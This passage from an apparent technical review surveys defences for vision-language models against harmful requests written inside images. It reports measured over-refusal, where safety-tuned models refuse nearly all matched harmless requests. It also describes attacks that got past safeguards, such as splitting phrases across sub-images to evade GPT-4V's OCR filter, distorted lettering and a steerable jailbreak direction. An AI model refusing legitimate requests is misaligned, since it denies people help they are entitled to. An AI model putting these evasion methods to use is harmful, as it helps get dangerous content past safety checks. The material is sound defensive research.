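Suppose one answer to the request for help reading a partner's messages declines but gives some useful advice on raising the worry with the partner. If the judge scores it *u* = 3 and *h* = 0, its reward is 3 × 0.35<sup>0</sup> = 3. Another answer gives clear and complete instructions for getting into the phone and scores *u* = 5 and *h* = 4, so its reward is 5 × 0.35<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.075. Even with one point of risk, a complete answer would earn 1.75, less than the safe answer.

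The formula also discourages empty refusals. The scoring guide gives *u* = 0 to an answer that refuses without engaging with the question, so its reward is zero however safe it is. A bare refusal therefore scores slightly below the complete harmful instructions in the example. Ma and colleagues chose a reward that never goes negative because subtracting risk from usefulness can make it comparatively attractive to say nothing of substance.

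#### The caption reward

To score the caption, SafeCap passes it with the original question to a text-only model, Qwen3-4B, which never sees the image and does not change during training. That model writes its own answer. The judge then compares this with the answer from the model in training and sets *g* = 1 if they agree about safety, or *g* = 0 if they don't. They agree if both recognise a risk, or if neither identifies one and neither gives unsafe advice. The judge also gives the caption a score *u*(*c*) from 0 to 5 for how much it describes:

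$$R_{\text{caption}} = g \times u(c)$$

This somewhat encourages the model to include the words of a rendered request in its caption. Suppose it refuses the request about the partner's messages, but its caption mentions only "a white sheet with a question on it". Nothing in that caption indicates a risk to the text-only model, so the two answers disagree and the caption scores zero. If the caption quotes the question, the text-only model is more likely to recognise the risk too, in which case the caption receives its full descriptive score.

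But agreement can also reward a shared mistake. If the caption leaves out the harmful words and neither model identifies a risk, *g* is still 1 as long as neither answer gives unsafe advice. The descriptive score doesn't prevent this, because it covers six things (the main subject, its attributes, actions, layout, setting and visible text) and a caption can score 4 out of 5 while covering only four or five of them.

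The judge scores the caption without seeing the image, so it can reward an invented detail as much as a real one. Ma and colleagues withheld the image to avoid relying on another vision model that might misread it. They checked the rollouts by hand during training and saw no systematic invention. A single wrong word could reverse the meaning of a transcript, though it does little harm in most captions.

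#### Combining the rewards

The three rewards vary by different amounts, and a simple sum could let the one with the widest spread dominate. SafeCap therefore normalises each reward separately within the group of eight. For rollout *i* and reward *k*, it subtracts the group's mean μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\tilde r_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + 10^{-6}}$$

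It then adds them with a weight of 1 for the answer and 0.5 each for the caption and the format:

$$A_i = 0.5\,\tilde r_{i,\text{format}} + 0.5\,\tilde r_{i,\text{caption}} + \tilde r_{i,\text{answer}}$$

If four of the eight answers earn 3 and the other four earn 0.075, as in the example above, the normalised answer rewards are +1 and −1. If all eight pass the format check, the format reward contributes nothing because it is the same for every answer.

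Normalising can also turn a trivial difference into a large one. Suppose four rollouts are bare refusals that get an answer reward of 0, and four give the dangerous instructions and get 0.075. After normalising, the refusals get −1 and the instructions get +1. The caption reward would probably be higher for the refusals, but it has half the weight, so the dangerous answers would still score higher in total. Such groups may be rare, since many refusals include some explanation and the judge might not count dangerous instructions as meeting a legitimate need. SafeCap made four small models 3.7 to 19 points safer overall when they captioned first, but a developer adapting this reward would want to check how it scores short refusals.

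The combined value applies to the whole output, so training raises or lowers the probability of the caption and the answer together. When a dangerous answer follows an accurate caption, training usually makes both less likely.

#### Which parts of the reward mattered

Ma and colleagues retrained the model with one part of the method removed at a time. The table shows how the results differ from those of the full method when the model writes a caption before answering.

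| Part removed | Change in average safety | Change in average score on ordinary image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | −6.5 points | −1.3 points |
| Caption reward | −2.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Separate normalisation | −2.0 points | +0.4 points |

The answer reward contributed most to safety. The caption reward helped less with safety but more with ordinary tasks, perhaps because it encourages the model to look at the image carefully. The model still writes a caption when the caption reward is removed, so this result doesn't show how much writing one helps. A fairer test would train a second model with the same answer reward and no caption, which the ablations do not include.

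The strength of the risk penalty made a modest difference. Partway through training, lowering γ to 0.20 raised average safety by 1.7 points, and raising it to 0.50 lowered safety by 1.5. Replacing the formula with a linear one, which subtracts a multiple of the risk score from the usefulness score, raised safety by 5.1 points when the model captioned first but lowered performance on ordinary tasks. With the linear formula, the model also refused more often on all four safety tests where the researchers checked refusals, and its refusal rate on FigStep rose from 55% to 63%. Some of the extra safety may therefore have come from refusing more readily.

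One published example suggests that a good caption alone doesn't make a model refuse a harmful request. The user shows the model a picture of a pistol and a picture of an online marketplace, and asks how to buy the first from the second. Before training, the model's caption identified the pistol and compared the website to a marketplace for illicit goods, but the model then listed the steps for buying the gun. After training, it wrote a similar caption and refused, so the main change here was in how it used the description.

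### Judging the image or the typed question first

In SafeCap, the safety judgement is implicit because the model writes a caption and then an answer, with no separate verdict that a developer can check. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, have the model state a verdict and base a reward on it. They argue that training a model to imitate written reasoning doesn't test whether the reasoning is correct, while a safe-or-unsafe label is easy to compare with a known answer.

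Their model captions the image, then labels the image, the typed text and their combination as safe or unsafe, each in its own tag. It then summarises its reasoning and either refuses or answers. The training set contains about 3,000 pairs of images and instructions. GPT-5 rated the safety of each image, text and combination from 0 to 10, along with its confidence, and the researchers dropped any example with a middling safety rating or a confidence below 7. They also rendered 300 text samples as images, so the training included some written requests.

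The reward depends on the tags and on what the model does:

$$R = F \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}})$$

*F* is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 if it doesn't. If the model labels the combination correctly, *R*<sub>tag</sub> is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each correct label on the image and the text. If it gets the combination wrong, *R*<sub>tag</sub> is 0. *R*<sub>behaviour</sub> is 1 only if the model labels the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

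When an image contains a harmful request and the typed prompt is harmless, the correct labels are unsafe for the image, safe for the prompt and unsafe for the combination. A model that gives all three labels and refuses scores 1. If it gives the right labels but answers anyway, it scores 0.5. If its only mistake is labeling the image safe, it scores 0.875, a small penalty for misjudging the part that contains the request. If it labels the combination safe, it scores 0.

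SafeGRPO's reward has no term for the caption, so a model could write a vague or inaccurate one and still receive the full reward if its labels and final action were correct. SafeGRPO also detects refusals by looking for expressions such as "cannot" and "unsafe". A helpful answer warning that it is unsafe to mix two cleaning products could therefore count as a refusal, although Rong and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

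*PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to judge the typed question first, then caption the image with that question in mind, reason about the two together, and finally answer or refuse. GPT-4o wrote the first step of the training examples from the typed question alone. If a typed question is plainly harmful, the model can refuse without describing the image.

When the request is rendered in the image, the typed question is usually harmless, so the model at first sees nothing wrong. The defence then depends on the model transcribing the words in its caption and overruling its initial verdict in its later reasoning. PRISM includes training examples in which this happens. In one, the typed prompt asks for help restoring missing words in a game, and the image contains a title in which harmless food names replace the real words. The model finds no violation in the first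 step and copies the title exactly into its caption. In the reasoning step, it decodes the title, recognises a request that could enable harassment, and refuses.

A model that judges the typed question first can still catch a harmful request rendered in the image, but it will already have stated that the request looks fine. If it gives that statement too much weight, it could caption the image carelessly or fail to reconsider. SafeGRPO avoids this by labelling the image, which contains the harmful words, before the text.

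The separation is also weaker in use than in the training data, because the trained model can see the image when it writes the first step, whereas GPT-4o couldn't. When asked about the average time to get out of bed according to a flowchart, a PRISM model mentioned the alarm and the snooze button in its first step, before the caption, although the typed question included neither detail.

Li and colleagues tested the steps by making a trained PRISM model skip them. Attack success on difficult examples from MIS rose from 11% to 14.5% without the caption, to 19% without the judgement of the typed question, and to 29.5% without either. Skipping the reasoning step raised it to 20%. Each step therefore reduced attack success, and the caption and the judgement of the typed question each partly compensated for the loss of the other. These tests used pictures of objects, however, so the caption might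 matter more when the harmful content is written text.

### Giving each step its own credit

After training on about 6,000 written examples, PRISM continues with preference training, which makes the better of two outputs more likely. To produce the pairs, the model generates up to three alternatives at each of the four steps, forming a tree. GPT-4o scores the alternatives, and a search procedure focuses on promising branches while still trying others. The resulting 10,000 pairs include comparisons between captions and between reasoning steps.

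In an ordinary tree search, a bad final answer lowers the score of every step that led to it. The main design decision in PRISM, by Li and colleagues, was to keep each safety score with the step it rates and pass only helpfulness scores back to earlier steps. On Qwen2-VL, this reduced attack success on MIS to 6%, compared with 11% when safety scores were also passed back. The score on a test of general usefulness rose from 43 to 49.

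A model can accurately transcribe a harmful request and then either refuse it or give a dangerous answer. If training penalizes the transcript whenever the answer is dangerous, the model might learn to leave out alarming words and would then judge later requests from incomplete transcripts. Scoring the transcript separately from the answer would avoid this.

PRISM's own caption scores would not suit transcription training, though. Under its scoring guide, GPT-4o gives the lowest mark when the model describes an image for an unsafe question and a high mark when it declines to. Applied to requests rendered as images, this scoring could teach a model not to transcribe the words it is supposed to judge.

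### Captions that may include the words

The six methods differ in how much they encourage a model to mention the words in an image, but none requires a verbatim transcript.

| Method | What the model writes before responding | How it treats words in the image |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCap | A detailed caption | Visible text is one of six things that can raise the caption's score |
| SafeGRPO | A caption and three safety labels | The reward does not cover them |
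| PRISM | A judgement of the typed question, a caption and reasoning | The caption can quote them if they bear on the question |
| SURE | An analysis of the image, the user's intent and the risk | The analysis can quote them but does not have to |
| SafeCoT | A reason for refusing, sometimes with a description | The longer reasons occasionally quote them |
| MIS | The contents of two images and their combined risk | The images show objects instead of written requests |

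SURE comes closest to transcribe-first training, because its harmful examples are requests rendered in images and its traces include an attempt to identify what the user is asking. In one published example, the image has the words "spamming techniques" along the bottom, and the trace quotes them before explaining why the model should refuse. Because the phrase is so short, quoting it is nearly a full transcription.

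SafeCap needs a language model to judge its captions because a photograph has no single correct caption. A developer who wanted exact transcripts could add a simpler reward. When developers render a request as an image themselves, they already have the original text, so a simple program can count the characters that differ between it and the transcript. This comparison avoids the risk that a judge will reward invented details.

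A reward based on character counts would still need to be combined with a reward for the verdict. Dropping "without them knowing" from the question about a partner's messages would remove about a third of the characters and lose the model a similar share of the reward, but dropping "not" from a long safety warning would lose it almost nothing, even though the meaning would be reversed. Harmless twins could also help, since a model that skips the few words separating the two versions would give them the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

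## The case for teaching refusal without a transcript

If a model already recognises a harmful request in an image but answers it anyway, training it to refuse directly might work better than training it to transcribe the text first. Without a transcript, the model couldn't lose crucial words in copying, and a user couldn't get round the defence by asking it to skip that step. The same training could also cover harmful pictures that contain no words.

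The methods in this section change the model's internal representations or fine-tune its responses. None of them has the model write a transcript or a caption.

### Removing the shift towards compliance

Wei and colleagues call their explanation "recognize but fail to refuse". To test it, they compared harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered, known as jailbreaks. At each layer, they took the model's representation of the last token in the prompt, which strongly influences how the reply begins. They averaged these representations over 50 jailbreaks (μ<sub>jail</sub>) and over 50 refusals (μ<sub>ref</sub>). The jailbreak direction *d* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

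$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

They then ran each request with its image and again without it. If *h*(*I*, *p*) and *h*(*p*) are the two representations, the image moves the request along the jailbreak direction by

$$s = \big(h(I,p) - h(p)\big) \cdot d$$

An image changes the representation in many ways, most of which reflect what the picture shows. The value *s* measures only the part of the change that points from refusal towards compliance.

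As the model begins its reply, a defence called JRS-Rem removes the part of the image's effect on the representation that lies along the jailbreak direction, but only if that part is more than 20% of the size of the whole change. If an image changes the representation by 10 units, 4 of them along the jailbreak direction, the ratio is 40%, so JRS-Rem removes those 4 units and keeps the rest. The ratio was usually above 30% for jailbreaks and below 10% for harmless inputs, so the method leaves most harmless inputs unchanged.

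On LLaVA-1.5-7B, JRS-Rem cut attack success from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES, a set of harmful requests with matching images, and from 81.4% to 11.7% on a similar set called MM-SafetyBench. Accuracy on school science questions did not change. Removing the same amount along a random direction had almost no effect. When the researchers instead pushed refused requests along the jailbreak direction, the model answered 68% to 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. Together, these results are good evidence that the jailbreak direction controls refusal in this model.

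Wei and colleagues also tested a version of ECSO that always replaced the image with a caption. It left attack success at 31.6% on HADES and 23.1% on MM-SafetyBench, and science accuracy fell from 64% to 58%. The comparison is with prompted captioning rather than transcription.

These tests used typed harmful requests, but the researchers also ran some that were closer to a rendered request. In those, the typed prompt was harmless, such as an instruction to demonstrate "this activity", and the image showed the activity as a picture with a written label. In these tests on HADES, JRS-Rem lowered attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B only from 67% to 35%, but lowered it on two other models from about 67% to 9% and 4%.

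When the request is typed, the run without the image still contains it, so the subtraction isolates the effect of adding the image. When the request is in the image, the run without the image contains only a harmless prompt, so the shift also includes the effect of the request itself.

The defence has less to fix in newer models, at least when the request is typed. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attacks succeeded 2% to 7% of the time before the defence and 1% to 3% after it.

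The evidence that the model recognises the harm is weaker than the evidence that the direction controls refusal. Wei and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could separate harmless requests from jailbreaks using the model's representations. But the harmless requests came from an ordinary instruction data set and the harmful ones from attack benchmarks, so the classifier might have relied on differences in topic or wording. They also searched harmful answers for safety warnings, but they counted phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless advice.

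### Moving image inputs across the refusal boundary

JRS-Rem has to intervene every time the model runs, whereas MMAligner, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the model's weights. It uses typed requests to find the direction from the average harmless request to the average refused one, at the layer where the two groups differ most.

The researchers then pushed 20 harmless image inputs in that direction until the model refused each one, and used the median distance as the refusal boundary. To check that the direction mattered, they moved 50 other harmless inputs by the same distance. The four models refused 68% to 92% of these inputs, compared with 0% to 18% when the push went the opposite way or in an unrelated direction.

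In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 92% of typed harmful requests fell inside the boundary, but only 43% of the same requests did when they were split between text and image. MMAligner trains the model to move the rest inside. If δ is how far a harmful input lies beyond the boundary, with a negative value for inputs that fall short of it, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = 0.5\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{-\delta}\right) + 0.05\,\max(0, \delta)^2$$

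The first term penalises inputs that the model would answer. The second penalises pushing inputs much further than necessary, which can damage the model's other abilities. The loss is about 2.0 for an input 4 units short of the boundary, 0.2 for one 1 unit inside it, and 0.8 for one 4 units inside. A separate loss keeps the representations of harmless image inputs close to what they were before.

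Training used 200 requests from MM-SafetyBench and took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The average refusal rate on held-out harmful inputs rose from 38% to 99.8% across the four models, while scores on a general image test fell by about 1.1%. The trained models take no extra time to answer, whereas ECSO added about seven seconds per input in the same comparison.

Many of the test images had a harmful phrase written below a picture, so these tests are closer to rendered requests than Wei and colleagues' main tests are. On FigStep, which the researchers also tried, refusals rose from between 0% and 23%, depending on the model, to 100% in all four models. Judging by the percentages, the researchers used only about 22 FigStep prompts, but the change is large. Standard fine-tuning on the same amount of data left FigStep refusals between 0% and 32%.

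The improvement was smaller on SaLAD, a set of everyday safety situations that differed more from the training data, where the average refusal rate rose from 24% to 75%. The scoring instructions also defined refusal broadly, counting any response that only described the image. In one published example, the trained LLaVA-NeXT model responds to a request about hidden cameras by describing a camera on a wall. That response is safe, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful.

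Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected models on 1,000 ordinary image conversations, which can weaken earlier safety training. The MMAligner models still refused 83% of harmful inputs on average, compared with 44% for models that had received standard safety fine-tuning.

The JRS-Rem and MMAligner studies suggest different answers about whether the model recognises the harm. In the JRS-Rem study, Wei and colleagues found that jailbreaks remained distinct from harmless requests. In the MMAligner study, harmful image inputs lay much closer to harmless ones than typed harmful requests did. But the MMAligner direction combines recognising harm with refusing it, so an input could lie close to the harmless ones either because the model didn't recognise the harm or because it recognised the harm and didn't refuse.

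MMAligner checked whether the models had failed to refuse harmful image inputs because they misunderstood the requests. GPT-5.4-mini read the answers that were not refusals, and between 83% and 98% of them addressed the harmful request at least in part, so the models had understood what the user wanted. But a model can understand a request without recognising that it is harmful, and a transcript might still help in that case. MMAligner trains the model to refuse harmful image inputs whether or not a transcript would help.

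### Fine-tuning on rendered requests

A simpler approach is to show the model many harmful requests as images and train it to refuse them. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, tried this after studying why unfamiliar-looking images weaken refusals. "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the examples a model saw in training.

Their explanation resembles that of Wei and colleagues. A model learns to read from a huge range of images but learns to refuse from a much narrower set, so a moderately unusual image may weaken refusal before it prevents the model from understanding the request. When they made the lettering in rendered requests moderately irregular, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals fell from 59% to 36%, while a measure of how well it retained the request's meaning hardly changed. With severe distortion, the model began to lose the meaning too, and most attacks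 failed.

The direct test of whether the model recognises harm is harder to interpret. GPT-5 labelled only 6% of a set of harmful inputs as harmful when asked to classify them as harmful or harmless, yet it refused 98% of the same inputs when asked to carry them out. Asking a model whether a request is harmful may therefore be a poor way to find out what makes it refuse.

For the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers rendered 500 harmful requests in FigStep's plain layout and paired each with a refusal. They mixed in harmless image examples to limit over-refusal and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the result. They trained a second copy the same way on requests in irregular lettering. The table shows attack success on 50 held-out examples of each attack.

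| Attack | Before training | Trained on plain lettering | Trained on irregular lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, with plain lettering | 48% | 2% | 8% |
| Irregular lettering | 60% | 26% | 4% |
| Harmful pictures cut up and shuffled | 50% | 32% | 30% |

Each model became very good at refusing requests in the style it had trained on, although with 50 examples, a 2% success rate means one successful attack. Training on irregular lettering carried over well to plain lettering, but less well in the other direction. Neither kind of training helped much against the shuffled pictures, where the attack success rate fell only to about 30%.

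This limited transfer supports the case for transcribing. But developers can automatically render the same request in hundreds of fonts and layouts, so covering more styles of lettering would take fairly little work. A transcript would also miss much of the harmful content in the shuffled pictures, because that content is in the images themselves.

Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. The results cover only attacks, so they don't show whether the harmless examples in the training set prevented the model from refusing harmless requests.

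### Copying the model's own response to typed text

Fine-tuning on refusals requires someone to decide which requests the model should refuse and to supply the responses. Self-distillation gets both the decisions and the responses from the model. In Sun and colleagues' version for ordinary questions, the model answers a typed question and shows its working. The researchers keep the response if the final answer is correct, render the question as an image, and use supervised fine-tuning to make the model give the same response to the image.

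After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on grade-school arithmetic questions shown as images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and its score on typed questions rose slightly to 94.1%. Prompting the untrained model to transcribe and answer in one pass had lowered its image score to 18%. The training changed only the language model, which suggests that the vision encoder had already captured most of the necessary information. Training only the encoder raised the image score less, to 85.3%.

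The improvement also carried over to other subjects. After training on arithmetic, InternVL3-8B's score on images of general-knowledge questions rose from 34% to 68%. The models seem to have learned to treat questions in images more like typed ones, not just to do arithmetic from pictures.

Sun and colleagues tested only accuracy, on benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and document questions. They did not test whether the trained models refused harmful requests in images.

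A version for refusal would be easy to build. A developer could type the question about secretly reading a partner's messages, record the model's refusal, and train the model to give that refusal when the question appears in an image. For the matching harmless question about protecting one's own messages, the developer would train the model to give the same advice it gives when the question is typed. This would train directly for a smaller refusal gap, and the harmless examples would be as easy to produce as the harmful ones.

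The model would also copy its mistakes. If it answered 10 out of 100 harmful typed requests, unfiltered training would teach it to answer the same 10 as images. Filtering out wrong answers made little difference in arithmetic. When the whole model was trained, the score was 91.3% without filtering and 92.6% with it. Filtering would probably matter more for safety, because a wrong arithmetic solution still teaches the model to show its working, while a harmful answer teaches it the wrong behaviour.

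Self-distillation may improve refusals less than it improved arithmetic. The arithmetic scores rose mainly because the models stopped skipping intermediate steps when given an image, and a short refusal has few such steps to restore. If the model reasons about safety before it refuses, self-distillation could restore that reasoning, but the reasoning would often repeat parts of the request, making it close to a partial transcript.

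### The risk of refusing everything

The main objection to direct refusal training is over-refusal, which a test made up only of harmful requests would miss.

In *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) introduce MM-SafetyBench++, a benchmark that exposes this problem. They took harmful requests and made a harmless version of each by changing as little as possible. For example, a request for tips on evading taxes without getting caught became a request for legal ways to pay less tax. They then generated a new image for each version.

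The benchmark includes two fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One received safety training after its ordinary training on images, and the other received both together. The table gives the range across six categories of harm.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Matched harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no safety fine-tuning | 0–9% | 99–100% |
| Safety training added afterwards | 100% | 0–3% |
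| Safety training mixed in | 100% | 1–5% |

Fine-tuning replaced one indiscriminate behavior with another. The benchmark's combined score is high only when a model does well on both kinds of request. For illegal activity, it was 7.9 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 6.0 after either kind of fine-tuning. Mixing the safety data with ordinary image data did not prevent the problem, so the harmless examples that Zhou and colleagues mixed in may not have prevented it either.

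These results come from generated pictures, and the benchmark tests images containing written phrases separately, so the results are indirect evidence about rendered requests. They also don't show that a model needs a transcript to be selective. Qwen3-VL-8B, tested without any added safety method, refused 80% of the requests about illegal activity and answered 96% of the harmless versions. On sexual content, it refused only 38% of the harmful requests but still answered nearly all the harmless ones.

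The content of the training data may explain much of the difference. One baseline in the MMAligner study was trained on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, all paired with refusals. It reached nearly 100% refusal but also refused many ordinary questions, as expected after training on refusals to harmless prompts. In the SafeCoT experiments, training on written explanations reduced this over-refusal without requiring a transcript.

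With MMAligner, none of the four models refused more than 3.3% of harmless image inputs, in a test that seems to have used about 60 inputs. But its published harmless examples are questions about economic growth and vaccination, which are easy to tell apart from requests about hidden cameras or threatening messages. Wei and colleagues likewise tested JRS-Rem on general questions about science and everyday images. Neither team reports a test on matched pairs, where a method that moves every suspicious-looking image towards refusal would be most likely to fail.

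## The case for a separate reader and a separate judge

Transcribe-first training and direct refusal training both leave one model to read the image, judge the request and write the answer. The remaining option is to have a reader turn the image into text and a separate judge use that text and the user's typed prompt to decide whether the request is acceptable. The judge can run as a separate call or a separate program. Unlike one-pass transcription, this guarantees that the image can affect the verdict only through the reader's text, because the judge never receives the image.

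A developer can also test and repair each part separately. Suppose the system wrongly refuses the harmless question about how to stop a partner reading one's messages. If the transcript is missing the word "stop", the error is in the reader. If the transcript is correct, the error is in the judge, and the developer can replace the judge without changing the reader. Existing safety tests for typed requests will also work on the judge, without images.

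A system with a separate reader and judge can produce its answer in two ways. With a filter, the judge decides whether to allow the request, and if it does, a vision-language model answers with access to the image. With text-only answering, the model that answers receives only text. A filter lets the answering model use the whole image for ordinary questions, but that model may read words the filter missed. Text-only answering avoids this problem but loses whatever the text leaves out.

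### ECSO

The text-only approach derives from ECSO, which Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They based it on two observations about the open models of the time. First, the models were much less safe when a question came with a picture. Gou, Chen and colleagues tested five models on 1,110 harmful typed questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need. With the picture, four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without it, all five did so nearly 100% of the time. Second, the models were good at recognising harmful answers after writing them. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 of its own answers as safe or unsafe, whether or not it could see the image.

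ECSO therefore has the model draft a normal answer from the image and the question. The model then judges, in response to a second prompt, whether the draft is harmful. If it says no, the user gets the draft. If it says yes, the model writes a caption of the image with the user's question in mind. In a final call, it answers using the caption and the question without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

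This is prompted captioning, with no training and no requirement to copy words exactly, but the captions could still quote text from the image. In one published example, the caption repeated a phrase written in the image about hacking a bank account, and the model then refused.

ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers by 42 percentage points, to 90%, on MM-SafetyBench images of harmful phrases. On pictures with the phrase written underneath, the share rose by 38 points, to 86%.

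Turning the image into text can explain only part of this gain. When requests about malware were typed, the same model gave harmless answers 48% of the time. When the phrases were shown as images, the rate was 32% without ECSO and 86% with it. If ECSO had only restored the model's behaviour on typed text, the rate should have stopped near 48%. Gou and colleagues attribute such results to the instruction to be harmless and ethical. They also left out five of the benchmark's 13 kinds of harm because even text-only models did badly on them, and converting an image to text can't help much if the model doesn't reliably refuse the same request as text.

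The evidence for hiding the image is stronger. When the researchers gave the model both the image and the caption in the final call, the share of harmless answers fell from 92% to 86% on the typed questions with harmless pictures. It fell further on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image. Na and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect when they removed the image, so the image's importance seems to vary between models and tasks.

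ECSO had little effect on ordinary questions, mainly because it rarely went beyond the first draft. The five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers on three general tests. When Wei and colleagues captioned every image instead, accuracy on science questions fell. The draft check protects ordinary performance, but a harmful draft reaches the user whenever the model fails to recognise it as harmful. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* that attaching even a blank image to a disguised typed request let ECSO block many more attacks, so some of its benefit comes from answering again under safer instructions rather than from reading the image.

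### Answering from the caption alone

ECSO uses one model for every role. Ma and colleagues separated the roles to test SafeCap, their method for training a model to caption before it answers. They gave the captions and the users' questions to Qwen3-4B, a text-only model that they did not train. If the captions contained everything needed for a safe answer, this model should have done about as well as one given the image.

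The table gives average safety scores across five benchmarks before any SafeCap training. Higher scores are safer. "Base" models have not had the usual training to follow instructions.

| Model that sees the image | It answers directly | It captions, then answers | Qwen3-4B answers from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 39.4 |
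| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 |

The text-only model scored below the captioning model in three of the four cases. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, and SafeCap training reversed that result. The trained model scored 59.4 when it captioned and then answered, while Qwen3-4B scored 39.6 when answering from its captions.

Ma and colleagues then gave the same captions to a larger text-only model, Qwen3-14B. The safety average rose by 4.72 points, to 44.3, with gains on all five benchmarks. The captions had not changed, so at least some of the earlier failures came from the model that used them. Keeping the two models separate also let the researchers improve safety without retraining the captioner, though the average on ordinary image tasks fell slightly, from 45.1 to 43.8.

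Even the larger model responded safely to only 48% of the requests in FigStep, where the harmful content is written in the image, compared with 84% for the trained model that could see the images. A caption can leave out the words in an image, so the text-only model may often not have received the request. An exact transcript might work much better, but this experiment didn't include one.

The comparison also puts the separate model at a disadvantage because of training. SafeCap rewarded the vision-language model for safe answers, while the text-only models answered questions rather than judging them, with no training for their role and no instruction to check for harm. The results are therefore better evidence about giving captions to an ordinary language model than about using a dedicated judge. But any judge without the image would be unable to detect factual errors in a caption, a limitation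 that Ma and colleagues point out.

### When the filter misses what the model reads

Filters have been in commercial use for years. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes one for the company's first widely available model with image input. OpenAI ran images through an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores for any text the tool found, in addition to checking the typed prompt. With both safety training and a separate refusal system, GPT-4V met the company's target of refusing 100% of a set of disallowed prompts shown as screenshots.

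Gong and colleagues got past these safeguards by splitting a harmful phrase across several sub-images, so that the text in each one looked harmless. On 50 questions, attack success against GPT-4V rose from 34% with the ordinary FigStep image to 70% with the split version. They think the filter judged the pieces separately while the model combined them. They could not inspect OpenAI's system to confirm this, but a filter does have to judge the same combined request that the model will act on.

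Joining the pieces before judging them would help with that attack, but the judge can fail even when it has the whole text. When Gong and colleagues built a filter for ordinary FigStep images, the OCR program EasyOCR detected the text 89% of the time. Llama-2-Chat-7B, acting as the judge, marked only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool marked 30%, so most of the failures were in judging. Both judges are old, and a developer could now replace them with stronger ones while keeping the same reader.

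A mismatch in reading ability is harder to fix. Song and colleagues ran PaddleOCR, an external OCR engine, on the degraded images that had made their attacks most successful. It read 68% of the characters correctly, while the vision-language models they tested read 78% to 98%. The comparison is approximate because each model's figure comes from the resolution at which that model was most vulnerable, but it shows how a filter could miss the important words and pass a request that the model can read and comply with.

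A developer could respond by using a better reader, or by blocking images that the reader finds hard to read, though blocking would also stop people from using blurred receipts and old scans. The developer could also have the vision-language model do the reading in a separate call, so that the filter reads about as well as the model it protects. This is two-pass transcription with a judge added, and it gives up the independence of an outside reader. It also adds a risk that a conventional OCR engine doesn't have, because a vision-language model might obey instructions in an image instead of copying them.

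On clearer text, a dedicated reader can work well. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a moderation system for children that extracts the text from an image and passes it to a language model. It caught all 25 threats in a set of images whose safety depended mainly on their words. ShieldGemma-2, an image safety classifier without a separate OCR step, caught 84% and raised more false alarms. With only 25 threats, the difference is about four images.

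Giving extracted text to a model that can still see the image is a weaker arrangement. *Repeat-After-Me*, a 2026 study of prompt injection, tested defences of this kind and others, and reports that none brought attack success close to zero on all three of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How much an external reader recovers

If external OCR transcribed images perfectly, a model would treat a rendered question exactly like a typed one. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests how close OCR comes to this, using 1,500 ordinary questions. It gives each question to a model as typed text, as an image of that text, and as text an OCR program extracted from the image. Some questions also come with a separate picture, which the model sees in every version.

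| How the model received the question | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | InternVL3.5-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| Image of the text | 52.3% | 50.2% |
| Text extracted by Tesseract | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| Text extracted by DeepSeek-OCR | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Text extracted by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0% | 56.9% |

The best reader reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's loss from 6.8 points to 3.1, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 9.1 to 2.4. Tesseract, a much older program, made both models far worse than they were with the image, so using a poor reader can be worse than using no separate reader.

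Qwen3-VL-8B benefited mostly on knowledge questions. On those with no picture, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 raised accuracy from 58% to 66%, close to the 68% for typed text. On questions about what a picture showed, accuracy fell from 65% to 64%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining loss partly to a difference in how models handle pixels and typed text. But the model receives the converted question as text, so this difference can't explain why it scores lower on that question than on the typed version. The more likely cause is the extracted text, which may contain misread characters or lose the structure of formulas and code.

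These results measure accuracy, not refusal. They suggest that a good external reader would let a model apply most of what it learned from typed requests, including when to refuse, but a small loss in accuracy doesn't imply an equally small loss in safety. Misreading a formula may ruin a mathematics question without affecting whether a request is harmful, but missing a single word could hide the harm completely.

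### One trained model or separate parts

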